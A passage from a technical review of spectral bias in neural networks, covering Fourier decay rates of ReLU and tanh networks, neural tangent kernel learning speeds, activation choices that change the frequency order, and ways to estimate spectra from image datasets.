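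The bump's Fourier transform tends to 1, the area of the bump, as $k$ goes to 0. It vanishes at every nonzero multiple of $2\pi$, and its later peaks are about $4/k^2$ high. This rate of decay depends on the slope jumping by a finite amount. Rahaman and colleagues point out that $\sqrt{|x|}$, whose slope is infinite at its corner, has a transform that falls only as $k^{-1.5}$.

The $1/k^2$ law restricts only the tail of the spectrum. A layer of two ReLU units can compute the tent $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)$, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. Passing the output through the same layer again doubles the number of teeth. Ten such layers (twenty units) give a zigzag of 512 teeth, whose main wave has an amplitude of 0.41 and completes 512 cycles between $x=0$ and $x=1$. The law still holds for this function, but the amplitudes start to fall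 only beyond 512 cycles.

### Several inputs

With $d$ inputs, a ReLU network divides the input space into regions with flat walls and is linear inside each region. The main theorem of Rahaman and colleagues gives its transform. Leaving out a term that matters only at frequency zero, it is

$$\hat f(\mathbf k)=\sum_{n=1}^{d}\frac{C_n(\mathbf k)\,1_{H_n}(\mathbf k)}{k^{\,n+1}},\qquad k=|\mathbf k|.$$

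Here $n$ is $d$ minus the dimension of a region's face, so the walls between regions have $n=1$ and the corners have $n=d$. The set $H_n$ contains the frequency vectors perpendicular to at least one face with that value of $n$, and $1_{H_n}$ is 1 on this set and 0 elsewhere. The numerator $C_n$ depends on the weights and the direction of the frequency vector but stays bounded as $k$ grows.

A corner is a point, so every vector counts as perpendicular to it and the corner term $k^{-d-1}$ applies in every direction. In almost all directions it is the only term. The vectors perpendicular to walls lie on finitely many lines through the origin, along which the spectrum can fall as slowly as $k^{-2}$.

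The proof passes from each region to its walls, then to their edges, and so on down to the corners. Each step contributes a factor of $1/k$, and the process stops early if the wave is constant across the current face.

With two inputs the regions are polygons, and one can write the transform as a sum over their edges:

$$\hat f(\mathbf k)=-\frac1{k^2}\sum_e s_e\int_e e^{-i\mathbf k\cdot\mathbf x}\,d\ell.$$

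The number $s_e$ is the change of slope across edge $e$, and it is constant along the edge. If $\mathbf k$ is perpendicular to the edge, the wave is constant along it, so the integral's magnitude equals the edge's length and the contribution falls as $k^{-2}$. At any other angle $\alpha$ between $\mathbf k$ and the edge, crests and troughs cancel. The integral's magnitude is then at most $2/(k|\cos\alpha|)$, so the contribution falls as $k^{-3}$.

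A pyramid of height 1 over the square from $-1$ to 1 shows the difference. Its transform decays slowly along the horizontal, the vertical and the two diagonals. Along the horizontal axis, the transform is $4(\sin k-k\cos k)/k^3$, which has peaks of about $4/k^2$. At 22.5 degrees from that axis, it is at most about $25/k^3$. At $k=100$ these values are 0.0004 and 0.000025, a factor of 16 apart, and the factor grows in proportion to $k$.

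The slow directions hold most of the power at high frequencies. An edge of length $\ell$ produces slow decay when $\mathbf k$ is within an angle of roughly $2/(k\ell)$ of the edge's perpendicular, so the slow directions form narrow cones that cover a share of about $1/k$ of each ring of frequency vectors. Their power, the square of the coefficient, falls as $k^{-4}$, so they add about $k^{-5}$ to the ring's average, while all other directions add only $k^{-6}$. Multiplying by the ring's circumference gives a total of $k^{-4}$, the same as for a network with one input. In $d$ dimensions the cones cover a share of about $k^{-(d-1)}$ and the shell's area grows as $k^{d-1}$, so the total still falls as $k^{-4}$, even though adding inputs makes the spectrum fall faster in a typical direction.

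A network with one hidden layer is an extreme case because all of its non-constant content lies in directions where the Fourier transform decays slowly. The kink of each unit runs straight across the whole input space, so the transform is zero except on the lines perpendicular to the kinks, where it falls as $k^{-2}$.

Later papers sometimes quote the fast rate for every direction. In *Spectral Collapse in Diffusion Inversion*, Bourriez, Vérine and Genovesio (2026) study image generators run backwards to recover the noise behind a picture. They set the theorem's entire sum equal to $O(k^{-d-1})$. Some of their experiments represent an image with 4,096 numbers, which gives an exponent of $-4097$, but the correct exponent for a bound over all directions is $-2$. They conclude that the network cannot output the fine grain of the noise. But the theorem is about function frequency, while the grain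 of a noise image is image frequency. A ReLU network can copy its input exactly, as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ for each pixel, and this linear function reproduces any grain. They also found experimentally that training the network to predict the clean image instead of the noise largely restored the missing texture, and this result does not depend on their version of the theorem. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) states the theorem with its direction dependence and warns against turning it into one law with a fixed exponent.

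### How large the numerator can be

The size of the spectrum at a given frequency depends on the numerator as well as the decay rate. Rahaman and colleagues bound the numerator by a constant times $N_fL_f$, where $N_f$ is the number of linear regions and $L_f$ is the Lipschitz constant, the function's steepest slope. With one input, each kink changes the slope by at most $2L_f$, so the sum over kinks is at most $2L_f$ times their number. The 512-tooth zigzag has 1,023 kinks and a slope of 1,024, and at its main frequency the kinks' contributions add in phase, so their sum reaches this bound.

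The slope in turn cannot exceed the product of the layers' spectral norms, where a layer's spectral norm is the most by which its weights can stretch a vector. That leads to the cruder bound

$$L_f\le\theta_{\max}^{\,L+1}\sqrt d\,\prod_{l=1}^{L}d_l,$$

with $\theta_{\max}$ the largest weight, $L$ the number of hidden layers and $d_l$ the width of layer $l$. It grows exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width, and the largest possible number of regions scales the same way. For six layers of 256 units and a largest weight of 0.1, the bound allows a slope of 28 million, so it is far too loose to predict the spectrum of any actual network.

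It does predict which changes should help a network reach high frequencies. Rahaman and colleagues tested this by training each network for 60,000 steps to fit a single spike at $x=0.5$, which has a flat spectrum. Extra depth helped a lot, and much more than extra width, even though they increased width exponentially and depth only linearly. Raising the cap on the size of the weights also helped. Because the networks were trained, the results reflect both what an architecture can represent and what the optimiser can find.

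Rahaman and colleagues also try to prove the conclusion of their Experiment 2, that high frequencies occupy little of the space of weights. They prove that, among all weight settings below a fixed cap, the fraction that produce a coefficient larger than some $\epsilon$ at any frequency above $k$ falls at least as fast as a power of $k$. This is weaker than it sounds because, for inputs in a bounded box, the cap on the weights limits every numerator at once, so beyond some frequency no setting reaches $\epsilon$ and the fraction is exactly zero. The result gives no information about lower frequencies, where the fraction would be interesting to know.

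### Smooth activations

A tanh network has no kinks, and its spectrum falls exponentially. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* gives the exact transform for one hidden layer and one input. A unit $a\tanh(wx+b)$ contributes a coefficient of size

$$\frac{\pi|a|}{|w|\,\sinh(\pi|k|/2|w|)}\approx\frac{2\pi|a|}{|w|}\,e^{-\pi|k|/2|w|}\quad\text{for large }k.$$

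The weight $w$ sets how fast the coefficients decay with $k$. With $a=1$, increasing $w$ from 1 to 10 raises the coefficient at $k=10$ from about $0.00000095$ to 0.14, a factor of more than 100,000. As $w$ grows further, the unit approaches a step and its coefficient approaches $2/k$, which falls more slowly than the coefficient of a ReLU kink.

Multiplying a ReLU unit's weight and bias by 10 multiplies its output, and therefore every Fourier coefficient, by 10, so the shape of the spectrum does not change. Large weights therefore shift a tanh network's spectrum toward high frequencies but not a ReLU network's, even though the ReLU network's spectrum has a heavier far tail than that of any tanh network.

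### Networks with random weights

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, measured what these formulas leave open, namely the spectrum of a typical untrained network. They drew biases uniformly between $-1$ and 1, and weights uniformly from a standard starting range that shrinks as layers get wider, multiplied by an adjustable factor. They evaluated each network with two inputs on a grid of 64 by 64 points over $[-1,1]^2$, took the DFT and computed

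$$C_{\text{Fourier}}(f)=\frac{\sum_{\mathbf k}|\hat f(\mathbf k)|\,|\mathbf k|}{\sum_{\mathbf k}|\hat f(\mathbf k)|},$$

where the entries of $\mathbf k$ are whole numbers of cycles from 0 to 32.

This measure resembles the spectral energy centroid but weights frequencies by amplitude instead of power, so small ripples count for more. For the earlier example with waves at frequencies 2 and 9, it gives 3.0 instead of 2.2. Spectral leakage also affects it, so a plain ramp across the square scores about 9, while white noise scores about 25. Teney and colleagues rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1 over the observed range, which hides how high the simplest functions score. As a check, they used two other measures, the average order in a polynomial expansion, where a ramp counts as simple, and the size of the dictionary that a compression program builds for the output. All the measures agreed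 closely, so leakage probably does not determine how the architectures compare.

Virtually every random ReLU network had low complexity, whatever its depth or the size of its weights. GELU and Swish, which are smooth relatives of ReLU, behaved almost the same, with complexity rising slightly in deeper networks and with larger weights. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size. The single-unit formulas suggest this pattern. The ReLU result also shows how unusual the 512-tooth zigzag is, since each of its layers must place a kink exactly in the middle of the previous layer's output range, and random weights almost never do so in ten successive layers.

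Width made no difference. Teney and colleagues explain that the contributions of the units in a layer average out to something that does not depend on their number. Other components did matter:

- Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a layer to a fixed spread, removed the effect of weight size for all activations.
- Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity near the bottom at any depth.
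- Gating, which multiplies two signals together, raised complexity with depth and weight size, even for ReLU.

Training can still find the rare weight settings that produce complex functions. Teney and colleagues trained networks to reproduce a photograph from 40% of its pixels, then shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which preserves their sizes but destroys their arrangement. After shuffling, the ReLU networks returned to low complexity. Networks with the other activations kept some of the complexity they had gained in training, because part of it came from their larger weights.

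Teney and colleagues also tested whether the preference comes from the architecture or only from the starting point. They first trained ReLU networks on fast waves, then trained them further on slower ones. The fast components persisted at first but disappeared after enough training steps. These results, which they call preliminary, suggest that a complex starting point does not permanently override the architecture's preference.

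### An architecture with no preferred frequency

Teney and colleagues also built a network whose output has a flat spectrum when its trainable parameters are random, so it looks like white noise. The network has one hidden layer of sine units, one for each Fourier component on the grid. The input weights are fixed at the frequencies of these components, and training adjusts only the phases and amplitudes.

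This network favours all frequencies equally. When it is trained on part of a photograph, it fits every training pixel perfectly but fills in the others with what looks like noise, because it has no bias that makes one way of filling them in more likely than another. A network needs some bias to predict values between its data points, though not necessarily a bias toward low frequencies.

The best bias depends on the task. Teney and colleagues trained networks on lists of whole numbers from 0 to 15, with a label that depended on the remainder when their sum was divided by 10, 7 or 4. A smaller divisor makes the label alternate faster. Four-layer ReLU networks generalised only for the divisor 10, although they could fit the training data for the others. Some networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine units solved all three versions once the researchers tuned a factor that multiplies each activation's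 input. The faster the label alternated, the larger the best factor. Some activations failed at every setting, so matching the network's preferred frequency to the task was not enough.

### Learning the activation function

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, learned an activation for each dataset, represented by about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trains a network with a fixed activation, and an outer loop adjusts the activation to lower the error on held-out data, using fresh weights and a fresh split of the data each time. Since the learned activations are piecewise linear, these networks have the same kind of $k^{-2}$ tail as ReLU networks, so the exponent cannot explain any differences in the complexity they prefer.

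They replaced the Fourier measure with total variation, the sum of the rises and falls of the output along a straight line between two training points. It is easier to compute in high dimensions, and they report that it correlates closely with a Fourier-based measure. But it depends on amplitude as well as frequency. A wave of amplitude $A$ that completes $k$ cycles along the line has a total variation of $4Ak$, so ten cycles of a wave give the same total as one cycle of a wave ten times as high.

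For classifying small images, the learned activations hardly improved on ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it ended close to GELU, which researchers had already adopted by trial and error. On the same images, the learned activations clearly helped when the network had to output the class as a single number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven. In that setting, the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. So the frequencies a network needs depend on how the labels are coded as well as on the images. Ordinary ReLU networks did worse than decision trees on most of 16 tabular datasets, and learned activations closed the gap. On 22 arithmetic and other algorithmic tasks, a single activation learned for all of them averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

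Complexity explains only part of these gains. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, networks with ReLU activations and networks with learned activations differed in accuracy even when they had the same total variation.

Some evidence suggests that transformers, the architecture behind language models, inherit these preferences from their components. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues had untrained copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, generate 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens. The sequences were fairly compressible. Replacing the model's GELU units with tanh or sine units made them less compressible, while using ReLU units made them more compressible. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) finds that changing the activation function can significantly improve trained transformers on a copying task.

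## Why do low frequencies usually come first in training, and when do they not?

There are two common explanations for the order in which training fits a target's frequencies. One compares the gradients that different frequencies produce, and the other calculates how quickly a very wide network reduces each pattern of error. An untrained network's bias toward some functions over others doesn't determine this order. Frequencies below are in radians per unit of input unless given in cycles.

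### The gradient at each frequency

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Parseval's theorem splits the squared loss into one loss per frequency, so the slope is also a sum with one term per frequency. Xu and colleagues calculate these terms for a network with one input and one hidden layer of tanh units, $h(x)=\sum_j a_j\tanh(w_jx+b_j)$. If $A(k)$ is the size of the remaining error at frequency $k$, the term for any parameter of unit $j$ is roughly

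$$A(k)\,e^{-\pi|k|/2|w_j|}$$

multiplied by a factor that matters much less when $w_j$ is small. The exponential is the same one that appears in the spectrum of a single tanh unit.

Suppose the errors at frequencies 1 and 3 are equally large. With an input weight of 0.1, the exponential is about 44 trillion times larger at frequency 1 than at frequency 3. With a weight of 1 it is 23 times larger, and with a weight of 10 it is only 1.4 times larger.

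Xu and colleagues state this as two theorems. The first applies to input weights within a small distance $\delta$ of zero. For all but a fraction $Ce^{-c/\delta}$ of these settings, the lower of two frequencies contributes more to the gradient of every parameter. The second applies to a target with just two frequencies. With the same rare exceptions, the loss at the lower frequency falls, and falls faster than the loss at the higher one.

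Both theorems describe a single instant, so they do not give the time at which either frequency reaches a given accuracy. The constants also depend on the target. If the weight is 1 and the error at frequency 3 is more than 23 times the error at frequency 1, the exponential no longer favours the lower frequency.

If the argument is right, large initial weights should destroy the low-to-high order. Xu and colleagues tested this with a tanh network that maps pixel coordinates to brightness, trained on every other column of a photograph. The first five peaks in the spectrum of one row of pixels converged from low frequency to high when the initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.08, but in no clear order when the standard deviation was 1. The network with the larger initial weights still fitted the training pixels well, but its output at the other pixels was very noisy.

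For ReLU networks, Rahaman and colleagues use the decay of the Fourier transform in a similar way. With one input, a kink where the slope changes by $s_j$ contributes a term of size $|s_j|/k^2$ to the coefficient at frequency $k$. A small change in $s_j$ changes the coefficient by $1/k^2$ times that amount, and a small sideways shift of the kink changes the coefficient by $|s_j|/k$ times the shift. So if the weights move at a limited speed, the error at frequency $k$ can change no faster than a constant times $1/k$.

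This is only an upper bound. It is half as large at frequency 20 as at frequency 10, but the kinks' contributions at frequency 10 might cancel, and then the error there would not change. So the error at very high frequencies must change slowly, but the bound doesn't determine which of two given frequencies has the faster-changing error.

### Learning speeds in very wide networks

The second explanation starts from the neural tangent kernel,

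$$K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x'),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights. It gives the effect that a small training step on input $x'$ has on the output at $x$. Let $r_t(x)$ be the network's error at input $x$ and time $t$. Under gradient descent with very small steps on the squared loss over $n$ training inputs,

$$\frac{dr_t(x)}{dt}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nK_t(x,x_i)\,r_t(x_i).$$

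The kernel normally changes with the weights, but it changes less in wider networks and stays constant in the limit of infinite width. With unlimited data, the sum becomes an integral over the data distribution. An eigenfunction is a function that this integral only multiplies by a number, its eigenvalue $\lambda$. The part of the error that lies along an eigenfunction shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$, independently of the other parts. If $\lambda$ is ten times smaller, that part takes ten times as long to shrink by the same factor.

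This derivation doesn't involve frequency. It leads to spectral bias only if the eigenfunctions are waves, or at least resemble them, and the eigenvalues fall with frequency. The eigenfunctions are exactly waves if the inputs are spread evenly around a circle and the kernel depends only on the distance between two inputs. The integral is then a convolution, which can change a wave's amplitude and phase but not its frequency.

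The kernel also connects the two explanations. Wang and Gu (2026), in *General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes*, study models that add up fixed functions with trainable coefficients. In such a model, the direct effect of the error at frequency $k$ on itself is the sum of the squared derivatives of the $k$-th Fourier coefficient with respect to the weights, the same derivatives that Rahaman's bound is based on. For ReLU units, trainable kink strengths thus contribute terms of size $1/k^4$ to the kernel, and trainable kink positions contribute terms of size $1/k^2$.

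### A network with a calculable spectrum of learning speeds

Macià and Nakamura (2026), in *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases*, work out the case where the kinks can't move. Their network takes one input between 0 and 1. In the continuous version, it has a ReLU unit with its kink at every point $z$ of the interval, plus a straight line:

$$g(x)=\int_0^1\psi(z)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-z)\,dz+b+cx.$$

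Training adjusts only the output weights $\psi$ and the numbers $b$ and $c$. Differentiating twice gives $g''=\psi$, so the network reproduces a smooth target $f$ exactly when $\psi=f''$.

To find the learning speeds, they compute the kernel and show that it inverts a fourth derivative. If the kernel turns a function $u$ into $w$, then $w''''=u$, with certain conditions at the two ends. An eigenfunction therefore satisfies $\lambda u''''=u$. Differentiating a wave of frequency $k$ four times multiplies it by $k^4$, which gives

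$$\lambda=\frac1{k^4}.$$

The end conditions bend the eigenfunctions near 0 and 1, but fast eigenfunctions are nearly pure waves in between.

The fourth power is the product of two factors of $k^2$. To produce a wave of frequency $k$ and amplitude 1, the output weights must equal the wave's second derivative, so their amplitude is $k^2$. The gradient for those weights is the error integrated twice, which divides the error's amplitude by $k^2$. The weights therefore have to change $k^2$ times as much at a rate $k^2$ times lower, so learning the wave takes time proportional to $k^4$.

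Each gradient step of size $\varepsilon$ multiplies the error along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1-2\varepsilon\lambda$. At the largest step the convergence proof allows, the error for a wave with one cycle across the interval takes roughly 2,000 steps to fall to 37% of its starting value. This takes about 33,000 steps for a wave with two cycles and about 20 million for one with ten. After $n$ steps, the network has learned frequencies up to around $(\varepsilon n)^{1/4}$, so doubling that range takes 16 times as many steps.

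The factor of 16 applies only to fast waves. Macià and Nakamura also analyse the activation $e^{-|x|}$ on the whole number line, where the eigenfunctions are exactly waves and each step multiplies the error by

$$1-\frac{8\varepsilon}{(1+k^2)^2}.$$

Doubling the frequency from 1 to 2 cycles per unit of input makes learning about 15 times slower, but doubling it from 0.1 to 0.2 makes learning only 3.4 times slower, because the 1 in the denominator is similar in size to the frequency term at those low frequencies.

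Ordinary training also moves the kinks, and the $1/k^2$ terms then dominate the kernel at high frequencies. A component at twice the frequency should then take about four times as long to learn. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (Basri, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019) derives this rate for wide two-layer ReLU networks with inputs spread evenly around a circle. For inputs spread evenly over the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, the learning time grows as $k^d$.

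### Uneven data and inputs outside the training set

The kernel's integral runs over the data distribution, so learning speed depends on how dense the data are. If the inputs of the fixed-kink network have density $p(x)$, the equation for an eigenfunction becomes $\lambda u''''=p\,u$. Where $p$ changes slowly, $u$ looks like a wave with local frequency $k$, where $k^4\approx p(x)/\lambda$, and learning that frequency near $x$ takes time proportional to $k^4/p(x)$. *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (Basri, Galun and colleagues, 2020) reports the same dependence on density for the neural tangent kernel on the sphere, where the time is proportional to $k^d/p(x)$. Learning the same frequency therefore takes ten times as long in a region with a tenth of the data density.

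Within a neighbourhood of the input range, the network learns low frequencies first, but it can learn a high frequency in one neighbourhood before a lower one in another. By the same point in training, the fixed-kink network learns detail twice as fine in a region with 16 times the data density. A Fourier transform over the whole input range blends these regions, so a wave that the network has fully learned where data are plentiful can look half-learned.

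Bowman and Montúfar, in *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks*, ask whether a real network follows the idealised speeds at inputs it has not seen. Rahaman's one-dimensional experiment could not answer this, because it measured the spectrum on the training points. Bowman and Montúfar compare the error $r_t$ of a finite network, trained on finitely many examples, with the error $r_t^*$ that infinite width and unlimited data would give. Up to a stopping time $T$, with high probability,

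$$\int|r_t(x)-r_t^*(x)|^2\,p(x)\,dx\le t^2\epsilon,$$

where the integral covers the whole input distribution. The bound is tighter along eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues.

The guarantee requires a width of order $T^4/\epsilon^2$ and on the order of $T^2/\epsilon^2$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. It covers deep networks with fully connected, convolutional or residual layers, provided the network starts out as the zero function and its activation is smooth, which excludes ReLU.

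The dependence on $T$ limits how high a frequency the result can cover. Learning an eigenfunction takes a time of about $1/\lambda$, so the theorem requires a width of order $1/\lambda^4$ to cover training until the eigenfunction is mostly learned. If $\lambda$ fell as $1/k^4$, doubling the frequency would raise the required width by a factor of 65,536. Smaller networks may well behave the same way, but Bowman and Montúfar stress that the theorem mainly covers the early part of training.

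### Changing the kernel to change the order

If the kernel's eigenvalues cause the order in which frequencies are learned, changing them should change that order, even when the network can represent exactly the same functions as before. Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022) found such a change in *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* when they replaced ReLU with the hat function, which rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 and stays there.

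Their theory uses $n$ units with evenly spaced, fixed kinks and trains only the output weights. For ReLU units, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue grows as $n^4$. For hat units as narrow as the grid spacing, this ratio stays bounded as $n$ grows. Both sets of units can represent the same piecewise linear curves on the grid, so expressive power can't explain the difference.

Changing the output weight of one ReLU unit changes the curve everywhere to the right of its kink, so a fast wave requires large weights of alternating sign that cancel almost perfectly. A narrow hat changes the curve only near its own peak, so each weight can converge almost independently. Away from the ends of the interval, the eigenvalues for hats lie within a factor of three of each other, though the slowest waves still have the largest ones.

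Hong and colleagues then trained networks in full. On Xu and colleagues' three-sine target, tanh and ReLU networks learned the waves in order, but the hat network did not. On Rahaman's sum of ten sines, a deep ReLU network had a loss of about $10^{-3}$ after 80,000 passes through the data, while deep hat networks reached $10^{-22}$ after 800 passes.

These two comparisons changed more than the activation. In the first, the hat network's initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for the others, and the experiment by Xu and colleagues shows that large initial weights alone can remove the low-to-high order. In the second, both the initial weights and the learning rate differed.

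A better-matched experiment used a slow two-dimensional wave as the true function and added a weaker, faster wave to the training labels as noise. The ReLU and hat networks had the same range of initial weights and the same learning-rate schedule. The ReLU network's error against the true function dipped early, when it had learned the slow wave but not yet the noise, and the shape of its error curve depended on the noise frequency. The hat network's error curves were nearly the same at every noise frequency. The hats here were a hundred times narrower than the standard one, which is equivalent to using much larger input weights, so the experiment tests narrow, local units more than the hat shape.

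Dolean (2026), in *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures*, multiplies each ReLU unit by a hat-shaped window, so that the unit affects the output only inside that window. Dolean compared these windowed features with ordinary ReLU features on a target that was the sum of ten sines with 1 to 10 cycles and equal amplitudes. Both models had 64 features and trained only their output weights. Dolean measured how long each sine took to reach 90% of its final amplitude. The slowest took $1.9\times10^5$ times as long as the fastest with ordinary features, and 4.5 times as long with windowed features.

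The first figure partly reflects the limits of what 64 ordinary features can represent, since even the fully trained model reached only 0.58 of the correct amplitude at 10 cycles. But the effect remained when Dolean also trained the slopes and kink positions. The windowed network then brought all ten waves to 90% of the target amplitude within 4,250 iterations of plain gradient descent, while the ordinary network brought only the slowest wave to that level.

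Another way to change the kernel is to turn the input into a set of sines and cosines before the network receives it, as many networks that produce images do. Dolean notes, in reviewing earlier work, that these Fourier input features concentrate the kernel on a chosen band of frequencies. The effect is easiest to calculate when a model adds up fixed waves with trainable coefficients. If the wave of frequency $k$ has height $c_k$, its eigenvalue is proportional to $c_k^2$. Wang and Gu work through the case $c_k=(1+|k|)^{-q}$ with $q>0$, in which the model learns low frequencies first. It would learn all frequencies at the same speed if the heights were equal, and high frequencies first if the heights rose with frequency.

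Wang and Gu confirmed the middle case numerically with equal waves in one, two and three dimensions. After $t$ steps, every frequency had moved a fraction $1-0.99^t$ of the way to its target, to within rounding error. Gradient descent alone therefore does not learn low frequencies first.

### Strong high frequencies and missing ones

When a target has a strong high-frequency part, the order depends on whether one measures absolute or relative error. For example, a target for the fixed-kink network might contain two waves, the second with twice the frequency and 100 times the amplitude of the first. Each step removes a 16 times smaller fraction of the second wave's error than of the first's. But the second wave's squared error starts out 10,000 times larger, so at first it contributes 625 times as much to the fall in the total loss. Judging by a plot of the loss, training would seem to learn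 the second wave first, while a plot of each wave's relative error would show the usual order.

A strong high-frequency wave can also disturb the order when the waves are not exact eigenfunctions, because the error at one frequency then feeds into others. For a target made of two such waves, Wang and Gu give conditions under which the error of one falls below a given fraction of its starting value, and stays there, before the other's does. The conditions limit how far the two amplitudes can differ. If the high-frequency wave is much larger, even a small part of its error can outweigh the low-frequency wave until the high-frequency one is nearly fitted.

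Their general theorems are weaker than the usual statement of spectral bias. If the Fourier coefficients of a model's building blocks decay faster than those of the target, then at high enough frequencies the model's share of the target's amplitude is close to zero throughout training. That remains true after training has converged, so a missing high frequency need not be one that the model learns slowly. For a target that is a single wave, they separate the two causes exactly. The share of the wave's amplitude that the model has reached at time $t$ is

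$$\ell_k\,(1-\rho_k(t)),$$

where $\ell_k$ is the largest share it can ever reach and $\rho_k$ is the fraction of the attainable improvement still to come. If $\ell_k$ is 0.1, the wave looks 90% unlearned even when the model has learned all it can.

In experiments with polynomials as building blocks, low frequencies were learned faster on average, but not in strict order. After 2,000 steps, the average share learned was larger in a low band of frequencies than in a high band, by factors of 4.1, 2.3 and 6.0 for one, two and three inputs. Within this trend, the share rose and fell from one frequency to the next. Wang and Gu also point out that the average learning speed generally approaches a positive limit as frequency rises, so a higher frequency isn't always learned much more slowly.

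A small change to a ReLU network can even remove a low frequency altogether. Put the inputs on a circle, with $\theta$ as the angle, and leave out the bias terms. Each hidden unit then computes a rotated and rescaled copy of

$$\max(0,\cos\theta)=\frac1\pi+\frac12\cos\theta+\frac{2}{3\pi}\cos2\theta-\frac{2}{15\pi}\cos4\theta+\dots$$

Above frequency 1, a network with one hidden layer of these units and no biases can learn only even frequencies. For example, it can learn a wave of frequency 4 but not one of frequency 3, however long it trains. Basri, Jacobs and colleagues identified this limitation and showed that adding biases removes it.

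### When the loss or the algorithm reverses the order

Everything so far assumes a squared-error loss. Networks that solve physical equations often use a loss that involves derivatives, which changes the weight of each frequency. For Poisson's equation, $-u''=f$ in one dimension, a common choice is an energy that exceeds its minimum by an amount proportional to the mean squared error in the slope of $u$. Differentiating a wave of frequency $k$ multiplies its amplitude by $k$, so this loss multiplies the learning speed at that frequency by $k^2$.

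Dolean's windowed model learned all frequencies at nearly equal speeds under the ordinary loss, so it should learn high frequencies first under the energy loss, and it did. The single-cycle wave was now the slowest of the ten and took 11 times as long to learn as the fastest, close to the predicted 10.5. With ordinary ReLU features this ratio was only 2.2, and the lowest and highest frequencies were both slow, so windowing made the speeds less equal here. An optimiser that rescales the gradient to undo most of the $k^2$ weighting reduced the windowed model's ratio to 4.4.

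Xu and colleagues trained a deep network on the same equation with a similar energy loss, and it still fitted the low frequencies first. Its kernel presumably favoured them strongly enough to outweigh the factor of $k^2$. They also ran the Jacobi method, a classical solver that repeatedly updates each grid value from its neighbours. Each update multiplies the error in the $k$-th wave on a grid of $n$ intervals by $\cos(k\pi/n)$. This factor is very close to 1 for low-frequency waves, so the Jacobi method removes them last. Xu and colleagues therefore built a faster solver by training a network to find the low-frequency part of the solution and then switching to the Jacobi method for the rest. The switch should come after the network has removed the low-frequency errors but before training time is wasted on the high-frequency ones.

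In models that learn to solve a whole family of such equations, the relative error alone can also produce an apparent spectral bias, as described earlier. In classifiers, high-frequency content can decline late in training, which a constant learning speed for each frequency doesn't readily explain.

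## How can a spectrum be estimated from a high-dimensional dataset?

Xu and colleagues point out in their overview that, for an MNIST classifier, even two values for each of the 784 entries of a frequency vector would give $2^{784}$ vectors, or about $10^{236}$. A dataset also consists of scattered images instead of a regular grid. Three methods work around both problems and need only the network's outputs on the images in the dataset. The projection method computes ordinary Fourier coefficients along only one direction. The filtering method separates slow variation from fast by averaging over nearby images. The kernel method replaces waves with patterns computed from the distances between images.

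### Projection onto one direction

Xu and colleagues pick a unit vector $\mathbf p_1$ in image space and keep only the frequency vectors $k\mathbf p_1$ that point along it. For images $\mathbf x_i$ with labels $y_i$, they compute

$$\hat y_k=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,e^{-2\pi ik\,(\mathbf p_1\cdot\mathbf x_i)}.$$

The number $\mathbf p_1\cdot\mathbf x_i$ is the image's position along the chosen direction, so this is a one-dimensional Fourier sum over unevenly spaced points. For $\mathbf p_1$ they use the first principal component, the direction along which the images vary most. The label $y_i$ is 1 if the image is in one chosen class and 0 otherwise. They compute the same sum for the network's output for that class and track the relative error at each frequency during training.

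The units of $k$ depend on how the images are scaled. *Frequency Principle in Deep Learning with General Loss Functions* (Xu, 2018), which uses an earlier version of the method, rescales the positions to run from 0 to 1, so a frequency of 3 means three cycles between the two images at opposite ends of the dataset. Without this rescaling, $k$ is in cycles per unit of distance, and storing brightness as 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 makes every frequency 255 times smaller.

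Xu and colleagues applied the method to two classifiers trained with cross-entropy loss. On MNIST, a tanh network with hidden layers of 400 and 200 units reached 95.1% accuracy on the training images and 96.3% on the test images. On CIFAR-10, a ReLU network with two convolutional layers followed by fully connected layers reached 98% in training and 72% in testing. Both networks fitted the low frequencies, which dominate the labels of both datasets, before the higher ones. Xu and colleagues found a similar order for other classes and for the other directions they tried.

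They also transformed each trained network's outputs on the training and test images together, and found the same dominant low frequencies as in the labels. They take this match as a sign of good generalisation, but it is weak evidence, because the CIFAR-10 network's outputs matched too even though it got 28% of the test images wrong. Five sixths of the images in that network's transform were training images, and a network can evidently match the labels at a few frequencies along one direction while making many errors.

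The sum depends only on the average output at each position along $\mathbf p_1$. If half the images at every position score 1 and half score 0, in a pattern that varies at right angles to $\mathbf p_1$, the sum is the same as if every image scored 0.5, however fast the pattern oscillates. Testing more directions helps, but it is impossible to test them all.

### The density of the data

With many images, the projection sum approaches

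$$\int f(\mathbf x)\,p(\mathbf x)\,e^{-2\pi ik\,\mathbf p_1\cdot\mathbf x}\,d\mathbf x,$$

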